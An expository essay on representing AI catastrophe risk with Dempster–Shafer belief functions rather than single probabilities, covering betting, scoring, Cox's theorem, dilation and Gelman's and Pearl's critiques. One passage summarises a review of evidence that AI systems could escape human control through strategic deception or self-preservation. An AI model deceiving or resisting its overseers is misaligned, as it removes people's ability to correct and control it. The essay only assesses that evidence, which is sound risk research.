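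Smets's theory uses the pignistic probability only for making decisions, which require a substitute for the missing evidence. In a report on the state of the evidence, giving the Belief and Plausibility themselves is safer.

### Would experts just repeat their probability?

"How certain are you that this risk will occur?" sounds like a request for a probability. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, every P(doom) already expresses how confident someone feels, given what they know. An expert who has just said 20% may well answer that they are 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one. Their triplet would be [0.2, 0.8, 0], which records no ignorance.

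Lohn expects experts to give a lower figure for certainty than for probability, as with the die, but the brief has no data to test this guess. Anyone can see why the two numbers differ for a die by counting its hidden faces, but there is nothing comparable to count for AI risk.

Asking experts how strong the evidence is seems better, because they can easily say that it is weak on both sides. Their answers would need a scale, and Shafer's comparison with a witness of known reliability provides one. But experts who have never heard of it could use the numbers quite differently from one another.

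Their answers could also add up to more than 1. Someone might rate the evidence for catastrophe at 0.7 and the evidence against at 0.6, which can't both go in one triplet because its entries must sum to 1. An analyst could treat the two figures as separate pieces of evidence and combine them with Dempster's rule, which gives roughly [0.48, 0.31, 0.21]. But if the expert had already weighed the two sides against each other, the analyst would be weighing them a second time.

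Another approach is to ask separately about a conclusion and the confidence behind it. Engineers use assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a way to assess them with belief functions. For each basic claim, the assessor chooses one of five grades from "fully rejectable" to "fully acceptable", then one of five grades of confidence in that choice. Lohn similarly suggests asking experts who have already given a probability what fraction of the information needed for the assessment they have. By Lohn's formula, a probability of 0.25 and a fraction of 0.4 give [0.1, 0.3, 0.6]. Experts can't mistake this question for a second request for a probability, but they have to estimate how much they don't know.

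Lohn concedes that policymakers should be as skeptical of Belief and Plausibility estimates as they are of probabilities. The estimates might be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probability, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. Finding out which is more accurate would take a series of catastrophes. Lohn proposes the change mainly to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

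### The trouble with "plausible"

Lohn counts it as an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are already familiar words, but their existing meanings can hinder communication. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) found in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* that even risk analysts define plausibility in several ways.

One recent assessment of AI uses "plausible" in a sense close to Lohn's Belief. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it, and would hold up outside the laboratory. The team concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible",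 meaning that there is evidence for it but with serious flaws. In Lohn's terms this is a low Belief. The Plausibility would be high, because Uuk and colleagues attribute the weak rating to the studies' flaws and not to negative results. A minister who read both accounts could easily mistake this difference in terminology for a disagreement about the risk.

The review by Uuk and colleagues still comes closest to answering Lohn's preferred questions, because it grades the strength and direction of the evidence and gives no probability. They consider the quality of evidence easier to judge than an exact probability. They also do not combine their eight ratings into one for loss of control, because nobody has a validated model of how the rated properties combine. An expert who answers Lohn's questions has to combine those properties mentally.

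Triplets would improve on the paper's labels in one respect, by separating conflicting evidence from a lack of usable evidence. The paper rates AI's ability to copy itself without help as "speculative" because one study supports it and another counts against it. A property gets the same label if every study of it is too flawed to use. Triplets could represent the first case as [0.2, 0.2, 0.6], for instance, and the second as [0, 0, 1].

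Lohn notes that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and that these could lead to more aggressive policy. But a high Plausibility can come from ignorance alone. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997 and the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 0.999. A headline that called an AI catastrophe "99.7% plausible" would be technically correct, but most readers would misunderstand it.

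### Where the proposal stands in risk analysis

Lohn presents belief functions as part of modern risk analysis and quotes Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, as saying that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk". The remark is about how to define risk, not how to measure it. Aven's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2016) separates the two and keeps probability as a way to express what experts know, alongside the background knowledge it rests on.

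In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) object, as Lohn does, that a single number does not show how much knowledge lies behind it. They propose giving decision-makers the probability, or another measure, together with an account of that knowledge. For AI, this would mean reporting "25%, based mainly on an analogy with human evolution and no direct data". Such a sentence avoids the problems of conversion and scale, and it shows a policymaker why the evidence is thin. Unlike a triplet, though, it gives an analyst nothing to calculate with when combining several experts' judgments.

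Flage and colleagues also report that risk analysts have not broadly accepted the alternatives to probability. A major objection is that the numbers these methods produce lack an operational meaning. A probability of 0.25 can mean that someone would pay 25 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, but critics find no equally clear test for the alternatives.

Probabilistic methods remain dominant, and belief functions are still in the minority. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) collected about 370 publications and sorted the methods in use into five families. They consider belief functions well suited to expert judgment when data are scarce, but criticize the subjectivity of the inputs and the lack of common standards for calibrating them. By "ignorance" they mean not knowing what the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are, which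 is deeper than Lohn's I. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" cover every outcome by definition, but an analyst who lists particular kinds of catastrophe can leave out one that nobody has thought of.

Lohn knew of no earlier use of Belief and Plausibility for AI risk. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules for combining experts' judgments give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that probability may turn out to be the best tool. Searches in early December 2026 found no published response to the brief.

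Criticism of P(doom) itself has continued, especially after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In *AI Doom Is Radically Uncertain*, Prassas (2026) doubts that such percentages mean anything and cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that for some future events "we simply do not know", a position that can be written as the triplet [0, 0, 1].

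Harford (2026) raises a different worry in *The problem with P(doom)*, and it also applies to triplets. He recalls a maker of mainframes that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would not have warned the company about laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government that knew the exact Belief and Plausibility of an AI catastrophe would still have to work out what kind of catastrophe to prepare for.

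## Is it irrational to hold degrees of belief that are not probabilities?

An expert whose triplet is [0.2, 0.3, 0.5] has a Belief of 0.2 in catastrophe and 0.3 in its absence. These sum to 0.5, whereas probabilities would have to sum to 1. Many philosophers and statisticians think that breaking this rule is irrational, even when the evidence is thin. Their best-known argument is that someone with such beliefs would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

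### A sure loss

The betting argument comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2015), in *Coherence in the aggregate*, describe it as a game between a bookmaker and a gambler. The bookmaker sets a price for a ticket on each event, and the ticket pays €1 if the event happens. The gambler then chooses how many of each ticket to buy or sell, and the bookmaker has to trade at those prices. De Finetti proved that the bookmaker is safe from a guaranteed loss only if the prices obey the rules of probability.

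Suppose the expert is the bookmaker and uses Belief as the price. A ticket on catastrophe costs €0.20 and a ticket on no catastrophe costs €0.30. The gambler buys one of each for €0.50. One of them must pay out, so the expert owes €1 and has lost €0.50 for sure. (The argument ignores the difficulty of collecting one's winnings after an existential catastrophe.)

The expert loses only because the game requires the same price for buying and selling. Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, drop that requirement and treat Belief as the highest price at which someone would buy a ticket, so Plausibility is the lowest price at which they would sell it. The expert would buy a ticket on catastrophe for up to €0.20 but sell one only for €0.70 or more. For a ticket on no catastrophe, the prices are €0.30 and €0.80. A gambler buying both tickets from the expert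 would now pay €1.50 for a certain €1, and no other combination of trades guarantees the expert a loss either.

Kerkvliet and Meester show that this holds for anyone whose bets meet three basic conditions. The person must accept any bet that is certain to win, must not care about the size of the stakes, and must accept two bets together if they would accept each alone. Such a person's prices are probabilities only if their buying and selling prices are always equal. The threat of a sure loss doesn't show that a rational person's two prices must always be equal, so a Bayesian needs another reason.

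However, a person can avoid a sure loss without using a belief function. Kerkvliet and Meester give an example with four outcomes. A cautious person considers two probability functions, one that gives outcomes 1 and 2 a half each and one that gives all four outcomes a quarter each, and pays at most the lower of the two values for any ticket. They would pay 0.5 for a ticket on {2, 3}, 0.5 for {2, 4}, 0.25 for {2} and 0.5 for {2, 3, 4}. With a belief function, the last price would have to be at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. The person's prices therefore do not form a belief function, yet they do not expose the person to a sure loss.

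To rule out such cases, Kerkvliet and Meester add a condition on how people should compare the guaranteed payoffs of collections of bets, and they admit that it needs its own defense. The statistician Peter Walley argued in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999) that belief functions are not general enough to represent some common types of uncertainty. The dispute doesn't affect triplets, because with only two outcomes any pair of buying prices that avoids a sure loss is a belief function.

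The drawback of having two prices is that the expert will neither buy nor sell between €0.20 and €0.70, and someone with the triplet [0, 0, 1] will never pay anything for a ticket on either outcome. Governments can't always decline to bet, since doing nothing about AI is also a choice. If the expert must name one price per ticket, the pignistic probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 are safe from a guaranteed loss because they sum to 1.

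### Bets that pay only on proof

In 1989 the French decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray described a betting game in which prices need not be probabilities, even when each ticket has a single price for buying and selling. Flaminio and colleagues explain that, unlike in de Finetti's version, the players may have learned only part of the truth when they settle the bets, and a ticket pays only if what they have learned implies the event on it.

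The expert's two tickets now have three possible results. The evidence may establish catastrophe, establish no catastrophe, or leave the matter open, in which case neither ticket pays. A gambler who buys both for €0.50 in total wins €0.50 in the first two cases but loses €0.50 in the third. Jaffray proved that prices in this game avoid a sure loss exactly when they fit a belief function, just as prices in de Finetti's game avoid one exactly when they fit a probability function.

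In Jaffray's game, the price of 0.2 given by Belief is an ordinary probability that the evidence will establish catastrophe, much like Pearl's "probability of provability". A Bayesian can accept the theorem and say that the expert has probabilities about what the evidence will show. But on that reading, the Bayesian has no grounds for calling the numbers incoherent. The more serious objection is that catastrophes harm people whether or not anyone has established that they are coming, so a policymaker can't rely on prices from Jaffray's game alone.

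Betting is also a poor way to find out what someone believes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, consider a bookmaker who thinks the gambler already knows the answer. A bookmaker who must quote a single price does best to quote 1 if their credence is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below, which reveals only which side of 0.5 it is on. If they can set separate buying and selling prices, they can avoid any loss by buying at 0 and selling at 1, which reveals nothing. De Finetti recognized that people might set prices strategically and preferred to score their forecasts.

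### Less accurate whatever happens

The most common score for forecasts is the Brier score. Someone who forecasts an event with probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. If their actual credence is p, they expect a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

This is smallest when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting their actual credence. A scoring rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

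Scores also give a second argument for probability. Treat the expert's Beliefs of 0.2 and 0.3 as forecasts of catastrophe and no catastrophe, and add up the two Brier penalties:

| Forecasts of C and N | Penalty if catastrophe | Penalty if no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The second pair, which is also the pair of pignistic probabilities, is more accurate in both cases, and anyone could have known this in advance. More generally, according to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), for every set of forecasts that are not probabilities, there are probabilities that score better whatever happens, provided the scoring rule is strictly proper and continuous and adds up the scores for separate claims.

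That proviso matters because other penalties don't always favor probabilities. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, forecasts of 0.2 for catastrophe and 0.3 for no catastrophe receive a total penalty of 1.1 if there is a catastrophe and 0.9 if there isn't, the same as forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55. With three possible outcomes, a forecast of 0 for each even receives a lower total penalty than a forecast of one third for each, 1 compared with 4/3, whichever outcome occurs.

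The usual objection to measuring inaccuracy by the plain difference between a credence and the truth value (1 or 0) is that this measure isn't proper, because it encourages someone with a credence of 0.2 to report 0. But the objection assumes that the credences people should be encouraged to report accurately are probabilities. *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* calls the accuracy argument circular, and its author holds that every attempt to prove that beliefs must be probabilities fails, because the conclusion is contingent and deduction alone can't establish it.

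Belief functions have a simpler defense, because Belief measures the strength of the evidence for a claim, not whether the claim is true. It is therefore fair to compare Beliefs with what the evidence goes on to establish, as in Jaffray's game, and by that standard no other pair of numbers is sure to beat 0.2 and 0.3. Defenders of belief functions must then concede that a Belief is not a forecast, and that anyone who wants the most accurate single estimate of whether a catastrophe will happen should ask for a probability.

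### Can anyone score a range?

Someone could instead score Belief and Plausibility together, as the range 0.2 to 0.7. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number is strictly proper for ranges.

The Brier score shows why. Suppose an organizer keeps it for single forecasts and wants to add penalties for the range 0.2 to 0.7: a if there is a catastrophe and b if there isn't. There are three possibilities:

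- If √a + √b = 1, the range has the same penalties as some single forecast. With a = 0.36 and b = 0.16, for example, it scores exactly like 0.4.
- If √a + √b is more than 1, a single forecast can do better. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, a forecaster who says 0.4 has a lower penalty whatever happens.
- If √a + √b is less than 1, some people with precise credences will want to report the range. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, someone whose credence is 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.18 for the range and 0.24 for the truth.

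A forecaster with a range of probabilities therefore never has a positive reason to report it, unless the organizer also rewards others for claiming to know less than they do. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude in *Scoring imprecise credences* that if rational credences can be imprecise, accuracy cannot be what makes them rational. A Bayesian will deny that rational credences can be imprecise. Someone who thinks that credences should respect the evidence can instead deny that accuracy is what makes them rational, but then needs another account of what makes a range good or bad.

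Calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecast that gives a range of probabilities. Forecasts that give single probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happen. The natural test for a range is whether the actual frequency falls inside it, but the range from 0 to 1 always passes. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, think that ranges can be judged only in relation to a decision and a source of data. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella receives a range of probabilities for rain, guards against the worst case in that range, and scores the forecast by the resulting loss. They find that the range with the best score need not be calibrated, although the two goals agree for single probabilities.

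More recent work has found ways around the 2012 result, all of which change what the forecaster has to do. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, confirm the impossibility and then bring in the person who will use the forecast. Suppose this decision-maker announces that they will act on the midpoint of whatever range they receive, and will pay the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. A forecaster with the range 0.2 to 0.7 could then report 0.45. The decision-maker instead announces that they will draw the weights on the two ends at random after seeing the report, so that only the honest range gives the right action for every draw. If the draw puts 90% of the weight on the lower end, for example, the honest range leads to action on 0.25, while the report of 0.45 still leads to action on 0.45.

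This makes honest reporting the best strategy for forecasters, but only if they judge their own prospects using the weights that the decision-maker draws. The decision-maker must also have enough options for different probabilities to lead to different actions. A choice between banning a technology and allowing it would not reveal much about anyone's range.

Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary Brier score and ask forecasters which single forecasts they would be willing to give. Forecasters who accept every forecast that is best according to some probability in their set reveal the set exactly. Those who choose the forecast with the best worst-case expected score reveal only the number in their range closest to 0.5. This second rule would distort surveys about rare disasters, because an expert whose range for catastrophe was 0.1% to 10% would report 10%, and one with almost no evidence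 either way would report 50%.

For now, the organizers of a forecasting tournament should pay for single probabilities on questions that will soon have answers, and ask for Belief and Plausibility without payment. Even paying for probabilities is imperfect, because, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out, a scoring rule that is proper for people who care only about average winnings may not be proper for people who dislike risk. On the question of existential catastrophe by 2100, belief functions have little disadvantage, because nobody can score any kind of forecast in time to reward the forecaster.

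### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued, without using bets or scores, that any measure of how credible claims are must be a probability, perhaps on a different scale, if it meets three conditions. It gives each claim a single number, that number determines the number for the claim's negation, and the number for "A and B" depends only on the numbers for A and for B given A.

Cox's theorem assumes that the degree of belief in a proposition determines the degree of belief in its negation. Belief functions violate this assumption by design. A Belief of 0.2 in catastrophe, for example, is compatible with any Belief from 0 to 0.8 in its absence. The theorem therefore can't show that belief functions are irrational without a separate argument for the disputed assumption.

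The proof also has a gap. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a finite example in which degrees of belief satisfy Cox's conditions but no rescaling turns them into probabilities. Additional assumptions repair the theorem, but the usual ones require infinitely many degrees of belief, which is hard to justify when the frame has two outcomes.

### The Bayesian reply: uncertainty about the probability

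The strongest argument for using probabilities is that they can already represent ignorance. Two experts might both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. The first is sure that the right model of AI development gives 25%. The second divides their credence equally between a model that gives 1% and a model that gives 49%.

Suppose a new study is eight times as likely to favor the correct model as the wrong one. The first expert stays at 25% whatever the study finds. The second moves to about 44% if the study favors the alarming model and about 6% if it favors the other. Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence would change it little. Only the first expert's credence is resilient, and we can describe this difference without a new theory of belief.

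Defenders of belief functions have to concede this point. Their complaint applies only to reporting a single number, and a survey could address it by asking experts for their models and the weight they give each one, or for the range in which they expect their credence to lie in five years.

One weakness of the reply is that a resilient credence may rest on little evidence. A credence can be hard to shift because plenty of evidence supports it, or because nothing anyone expects to learn soon would bear on it. In the adversarial collaboration, resolving even one of the best cruxes would barely have narrowed the gap between the groups, yet one participant called their own forecast very rough.

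The second weakness is that the weights on the models also need a justification. Kerkvliet and Meester give the example of a man who claims to be a child's father. A court that uses probability has to assign a probability to his claim before the DNA test, and it often chooses 50% without any evidence for that figure. The second expert's equal weights need a justification for the same reason. Adding a probability distribution over the weights doesn't solve the problem, because that distribution needs a justification too. A belief function can instead give both a claim and its negation a Belief of 0.

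It is also no easier to reward an expert for reporting a distribution over models than for reporting a range. If we can check only whether a catastrophe happens, an expert's expected score for any report depends only on their average probability. Both experts have an average of 25%, so no scoring rule can give them a reason to answer differently. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), which concerns a medical expert system, makes the related point that when diagnosing a single case, one should ignore the uncertainty about a probability and use the average. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) adds that there is no true distribution over probabilities to compare a forecaster's distribution with.

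The Bayesian can get around this when there are several related events. The chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for a coin known to be fair, but 1/3 for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Forecasts of pairs of tosses are easy to score. For AI catastrophe, the nearest equivalent is to score forecasts of intermediate events, such as the result of the study.

### An easy way out of hard modelling

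Some people who have used belief functions have a different complaint. In *Re: Total Ignorance*, a mailing-list message, Laskey (1999) recalls giving up an attempt to use them to distinguish friendly from hostile aircraft. Laskey had come to see belief functions as a dangerous "easy way out" because they let analysts avoid choosing a prior probability by relying on hidden assumptions that the analysts would probably reject if they understood them.

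The list's members were arguing about a dance at which 90% of the men wear hats, 80% of the women wear glasses, and prizes go only to the men with hats and the women with glasses. Even if nobody knows how many of the dancers are men, the share who win a prize must be between 80% and 90%. But an analyst who treats hats and glasses as independent gets a Belief of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that a dancer wins and a Plausibility of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. Rolf Haenni, a defender of the method, replied that total ignorance includes not knowing whether a prior probability exists at all. That reply is strange in this example, because anyone could count the men at the dance.

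The same thing can happen with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts of catastrophe are 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. If these are the only two scenarios and an analyst has no idea which is more likely, the probability given these forecasts must be between 2% and 10%. Combining the figures as in the dance example gives the triplet [0.002, 0.882, 0.116], so the Belief is 0.2% and the Plausibility is 11.8%.

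The analyst can get a better belief function by assuming that whatever would cause a catastrophe under slow progress would also cause one under rapid progress. The triplet then becomes [0.02, 0.90, 0.08], so Belief is exactly 2% and Plausibility is exactly 10%. The analyst therefore doesn't have to say how likely rapid progress is, but does have to say how the dangers in the two scenarios are related.

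## Do belief functions handle ignorance better than sets of probabilities when new evidence arrives?

An analyst who accepts the forecasts of 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress, but has no idea which is coming, can do without belief functions by keeping every probability from 2% to 10%. Many philosophers who reject single credences model a person's beliefs this way, as the set of all probability functions that the evidence allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. The committee has a single member if the person knows that a coin is fair, but a person who knows nothing about AI needs a member for every probability of catastrophe from 0 to 1.

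With only two outcomes, a set and a belief function can describe the same starting point. For example, the triplet [0.2, 0.3, 0.5] corresponds to all the probabilities of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.7. But people revise them differently. To update a set, a person applies Bayes' rule to every probability function in it and takes the new range. To update a belief function, a person assigns masses to the new evidence and combines them with the old ones using Dempster's rule. If the evidence is only that some event has happened, Dempster's rule never gives a wider range than updating the set does. It sometimes gives a far narrower one, and Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, considered this a reason to distrust the rule.

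### Dilation

Updating a set of probabilities can make a precise judgment vague, which philosophers call dilation. Smith discusses an example by the philosopher Roger White. You have no idea whether some claim p is true, but a friend knows. The friend takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads. You toss the coin and it lands with "p" showing.

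Either p is true and the coin landed heads, or p is false and it landed tails. If x is the probability you gave to p before the toss, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{“p” shows}) = \frac{0.5x}{0.5x + 0.5(1-x)} = x.$$

Since you knew nothing about p, your set contains every x from 0 to 1. Your probability for heads was exactly 0.5 before the toss, and now it is anything from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not p" had come up, so you knew in advance that looking at the coin would leave you with no opinion about whether it landed heads.

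Smith thinks this is plainly wrong, because nothing has cast doubt on the coin's fairness. The philosopher James Joyce defends dilation by arguing that what the coin shows is relevant to whether it landed heads. That is certainly true for anyone who has an opinion about p. Smith replies that this explains why the model gives the result, but not why the result is right for someone with no opinion.

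*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives an example that makes dilation look less strange. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, join a clinical trial, and a fair draw decides who gets treatment I and who gets treatment II. Before the draw, the probability that Oreta will improve more is 1/2. Then you learn that Tang has treatment I. The 1/2 came only from the draw, so it no longer applies. Whether Oreta will improve more now depends on which treatment is better, and you don't know that.

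### Belief inertia

Someone who starts with every probability from 0 to 1 may also be unable to learn anything. In White's example, a test tube contains either chemical X or chemical Y. You have no evidence about which, but you have a test that is right 90% of the time, whichever chemical is present. The test indicates X. White thinks you should obviously be 90% confident that it is X.

For someone who began with a probability of x, Bayes' rule gives

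$$P(X \mid \text{test indicates } X) = \frac{0.9x}{0.9x + 0.1(1-x)}.$$

After one result in favor of X, a starting probability of 0.5 becomes 0.9, and 0.01 becomes 0.083. Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 goes up, but the set still covers the whole range, because each value in it can be reached from some lower starting probability. More tests don't narrow the range. Ten results in favor of X multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, but the set also contains starting odds of one to a trillion trillion, which stay tiny even then. Gong and Meng show more generally that without prior information, this way of updating cannot learn from data, however strong.

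The natural remedy is to leave out the extremes. If you start with the range 0.1 to 0.9, one test result moves it to between 0.5 and 0.99. But you then have to justify choosing 0.1 rather than 0.01, and Smith objects that any such choice implies evidence you don't have. The philosopher Seamus Bradley is more optimistic. He argues that some sets of probabilities do better than a single probability at several tasks, including learning from evidence, but this doesn't defend using the full range to represent total ignorance.

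### Smith's case for belief functions

Smith argues that belief functions avoid both problems and are also simpler and easier to interpret. Having no evidence is about the simplest situation a person can be in, yet a set must contain infinitely many probability functions to represent it, while a belief function needs only a single mass. Smith makes the same comparison for Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The belief function assigns a mass of 1/3 to red and 2/3 to the pair {black, yellow}. The set contains every probability function that gives red 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 between black and yellow.

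This is a fairly weak argument, since "every probability from 0 to 1" is also a short description. The simplicity of belief functions also limits what they can represent. Pearl points out that no belief function can represent knowing only that each of three outcomes has a probability of at most 1/2. Each pair of outcomes would need a Belief of 1/2 and each single outcome a Belief of 0, so the three pairs would need a total mass of 1.5, but the total mass must be 1.

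Smith's argument about interpretation is more serious. In a belief function, belief simply means the strength of the evidence for a claim. It is harder to say which features of a set of probability functions correspond to something in a person's mind, and whether only the lowest and highest values count or everything in between matters too. Smith holds that no workable answer exists. The University of Sydney page *Professor Nick Smith* lists a 2025 paper on the subject, "Interpreting Imprecise Probabilities", as forthcoming in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. The question remains open, and *How to Read a Representor* (2025) offers a new "functional" interpretation of such sets.

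Defenders of sets of probabilities often say that vague evidence calls for vague beliefs. Smith answers that much of this evidence is unspecific rather than vague, like a drunk witness's report that the murderer was a man. Similarly, hearing that someone at school was caught smoking doesn't justify a parent in accusing their own child.

Smith also uses a crime to distinguish evidence that may be worthless from evidence that may point the other way. In one version, a detective hears a woman's voice on a bugging device, but there is a 10% chance that the recording comes from the scene of the crime. If it doesn't, the detective has learned nothing, so 0.1 goes to "a woman" and 0.9 stays on the whole frame. In the other version, the detective learns that a crime syndicate chose between a woman and a man by tossing a coin with a 10% chance of picking the woman, so 0.1 goes to "a woman" and 0.9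 goes to "a man".

Smith says that sets of probabilities can't describe the first case as one in which belief that a woman did it rises while belief that a man did it stays the same. With a set, the probability that a woman did it goes from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], so the probability that a man did it must go from [0, 1] to [0, 0.9]. But in the belief function, the Plausibility that a man did it also falls from 1 to 0.9. The two models contain the same four numbers, and Smith's point depends on treating Belief rather than Plausibility as the person's degree of belief.

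The distinction between the two cases is still useful, and it shows a problem with Smith's treatment of the test tube. Smith puts 0.9 on X and leaves 0.1 on the frame, so Belief in X rises from 0 to 0.9, as White wanted. But a test that wrongly indicates X has been used on a tube of Y, so the remaining 0.1 belongs on Y, as in the case of the syndicate's coin. With all the mass on single outcomes, no ignorance is left after one test, and the result is the same as a Bayesian's who assumed that X and Y were equally likely at the start. If only one tube in a hundred contained X, a result of X would be right just 8.3% of the time. Belief functions do escape inertia here, but they reach 0.9 even though nobody has ruled out that X is that rare.

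### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

In 2006, the statistician Andrew Gelman based a criticism on a similar collapse of ignorance in *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip*. The world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and you have no idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both tells you only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. How likely is it that the boxer won?

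There are four possible outcomes before the witness speaks: heads and boxer, heads and wrestler, tails and boxer, and tails and wrestler. The belief function puts 1/2 on the pair of outcomes with heads and 1/2 on the pair with tails. It puts nothing specifically on either fighter winning, so each has Belief 0 and Plausibility 1. The witness then rules out "heads and wrestler" and "tails and boxer". The 1/2 on heads now goes to "heads and boxer", and the 1/2 on tails goes to "tails and wrestler". Each pair still contains a possible outcome, so no rescaling is needed. The boxer's Belief and Plausibility are now both 1/2.

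For each probability distribution in the set, let x be the probability that the boxer wins, independently of the coin. The probability of "heads and boxer" is x/2 and that of "tails and wrestler" is (1 − x)/2, so after the witness's report, the probability that the boxer won is still x, and the probability of heads is now also x.

| | Before the witness speaks | After, with a set | After, with a belief function |
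|---|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Boxer won | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

Gelman disliked both results. The set of probabilities spreads ignorance about the fight to the coin, and the belief function turns complete ignorance about the fight into the same 1/2 that a simple Bayesian would start with.

This is White's painted coin with "the boxer won" in place of p. Smith combines the masses in the same way, gets 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for p, and counts the result in favor of belief functions. White had said that seeing "p" should not affect your opinion about p. Smith disagrees and compares the coin to a 100-sided die on which the friend writes the truth on one face and the falsehood on the other 99. Whatever comes up has a 1% chance of being true, so it is excellent evidence that the opposite is true. Smith thinks the coin is the same kind of testimony with a 50% chance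 of being true, and so justifies a degree of belief of 0.5.

The comparison leaves out an important difference. With the die, seeing "p" lowers your belief in p to 0.01 and seeing "not p" raises it to 0.99. With the coin, your belief in p is 0.5 either way. The coin shows "p" half the time whether or not p is true, so the result can't help you tell whether p is true.

What would decide between Smith and Gelman is whether these numbers have to match what happens in similar cases, and in which ones. Suppose that, unknown to you, the boxer would win 90 out of 100 such fights. With a fair coin tossed each time, we would expect:

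| | Coin and fight agree | Coin and fight disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Boxer won | 45 (heads) | 45 (tails) |
| Wrestler won | 5 (tails) | 5 (heads) |

The coin lands heads in 50 of the 100 fights, so 1/2 is right for the coin on average, whatever the boxer's record. But in the 50 cases where the witness says that the coin and the fight agree, the coin lands heads 45 times. For those cases 1/2 is wrong, while the set's vague answer at least includes the correct value, 0.9. For the boxer, 1/2 is wrong in both columns and overall.

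If frequencies are the test, Smith has a reasonable case about the coin and Gelman has the better one about the fight. Smith could reject the test, because there may be no series of similar fights and therefore no frequency to match. Gong and Meng conclude more generally from such examples that the model doesn't specify how the coin is related to the fight, so each method of updating adds its own assumptions, and no automatic rule can determine which assumptions are right.

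### Does Belief measure the wrong thing?

Pearl had traced this behavior to Belief being a "probability of provability", the probability that the evidence rules out every alternative to a hypothesis. But someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty. Pearl could think of uses for a probability of provability, such as estimating how likely shortages are to force a builder to change a design, but found few cases that also satisfied the assumptions behind Dempster's rule.

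In Pearl's best example, Mary has made a sandwich, either ham or turkey, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a fair coin and guesses ham for heads and turkey for tails. Paul's chance of winning is 1/2, but his Belief that he will win is 0, because neither result of the toss proves that he will. If Mary then tells Paul which sandwich she made, his Belief rises to 1/2, whether it is ham or turkey.

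This violates what Pearl calls the sandwich principle, which requires your present degree of belief to lie between the degree you would have on learning B and the degree you would have on learning not-B. Someone who acts on Belief alone might pay Mary to reveal the filling, even though they know either answer would have the same effect. In Gelman's example, Belief that the boxer won also rises from 0 to 1/2 whether the witness says that the coin and the fight agree or disagree.

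Shafer mainly argued in his 1992 reply that Pearl assumes there is a probability that the claim is true, when sometimes nobody has the evidence to construct one. "There is no P(A)", Shafer wrote about Betty and the fallen limb. People use belief functions when they can't get a convincing direct probability, not because they would rather know whether the claim can be proved. Shafer also disliked the phrase "probability of provability", because witnesses like Betty talk about many things, and listening to them will not prove 90% of the time that a limb has fallen on his car.

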